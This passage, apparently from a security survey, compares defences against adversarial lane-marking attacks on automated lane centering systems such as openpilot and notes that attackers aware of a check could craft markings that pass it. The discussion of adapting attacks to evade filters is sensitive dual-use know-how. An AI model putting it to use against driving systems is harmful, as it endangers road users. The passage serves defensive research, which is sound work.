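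*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* describes another defence from 2021, which uses the detector's uncertainty later in the chain, in planning and steering. It reports an improvement of 55 to 90% over the original openpilot under attack. Because this is a relative improvement rather than a share of attacks stopped, it cannot be ranked against the 58.5 to 68.0% for Kalman tracking. The approach depends on the detector being less certain when it is wrong, and an attacker who can influence the lane lines may be able to influence the uncertainty too.

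None of these experiments tests a width limit, a curvature limit or an innovation gate against an attacker who knows the check and designs the false marking to pass it. The figure of 58.5 to 68.0% for the unknown filter in the shadow study is best read as an upper estimate, because an attacker who included the filter in the search could concentrate on the stripes that it lets through. How far the figure would fall is unknown. Adapting the attack to the learned check roughly doubled the misses when the threshold allowed the check to reject 5% of real lines, and tripled them when it allowed only 1%.
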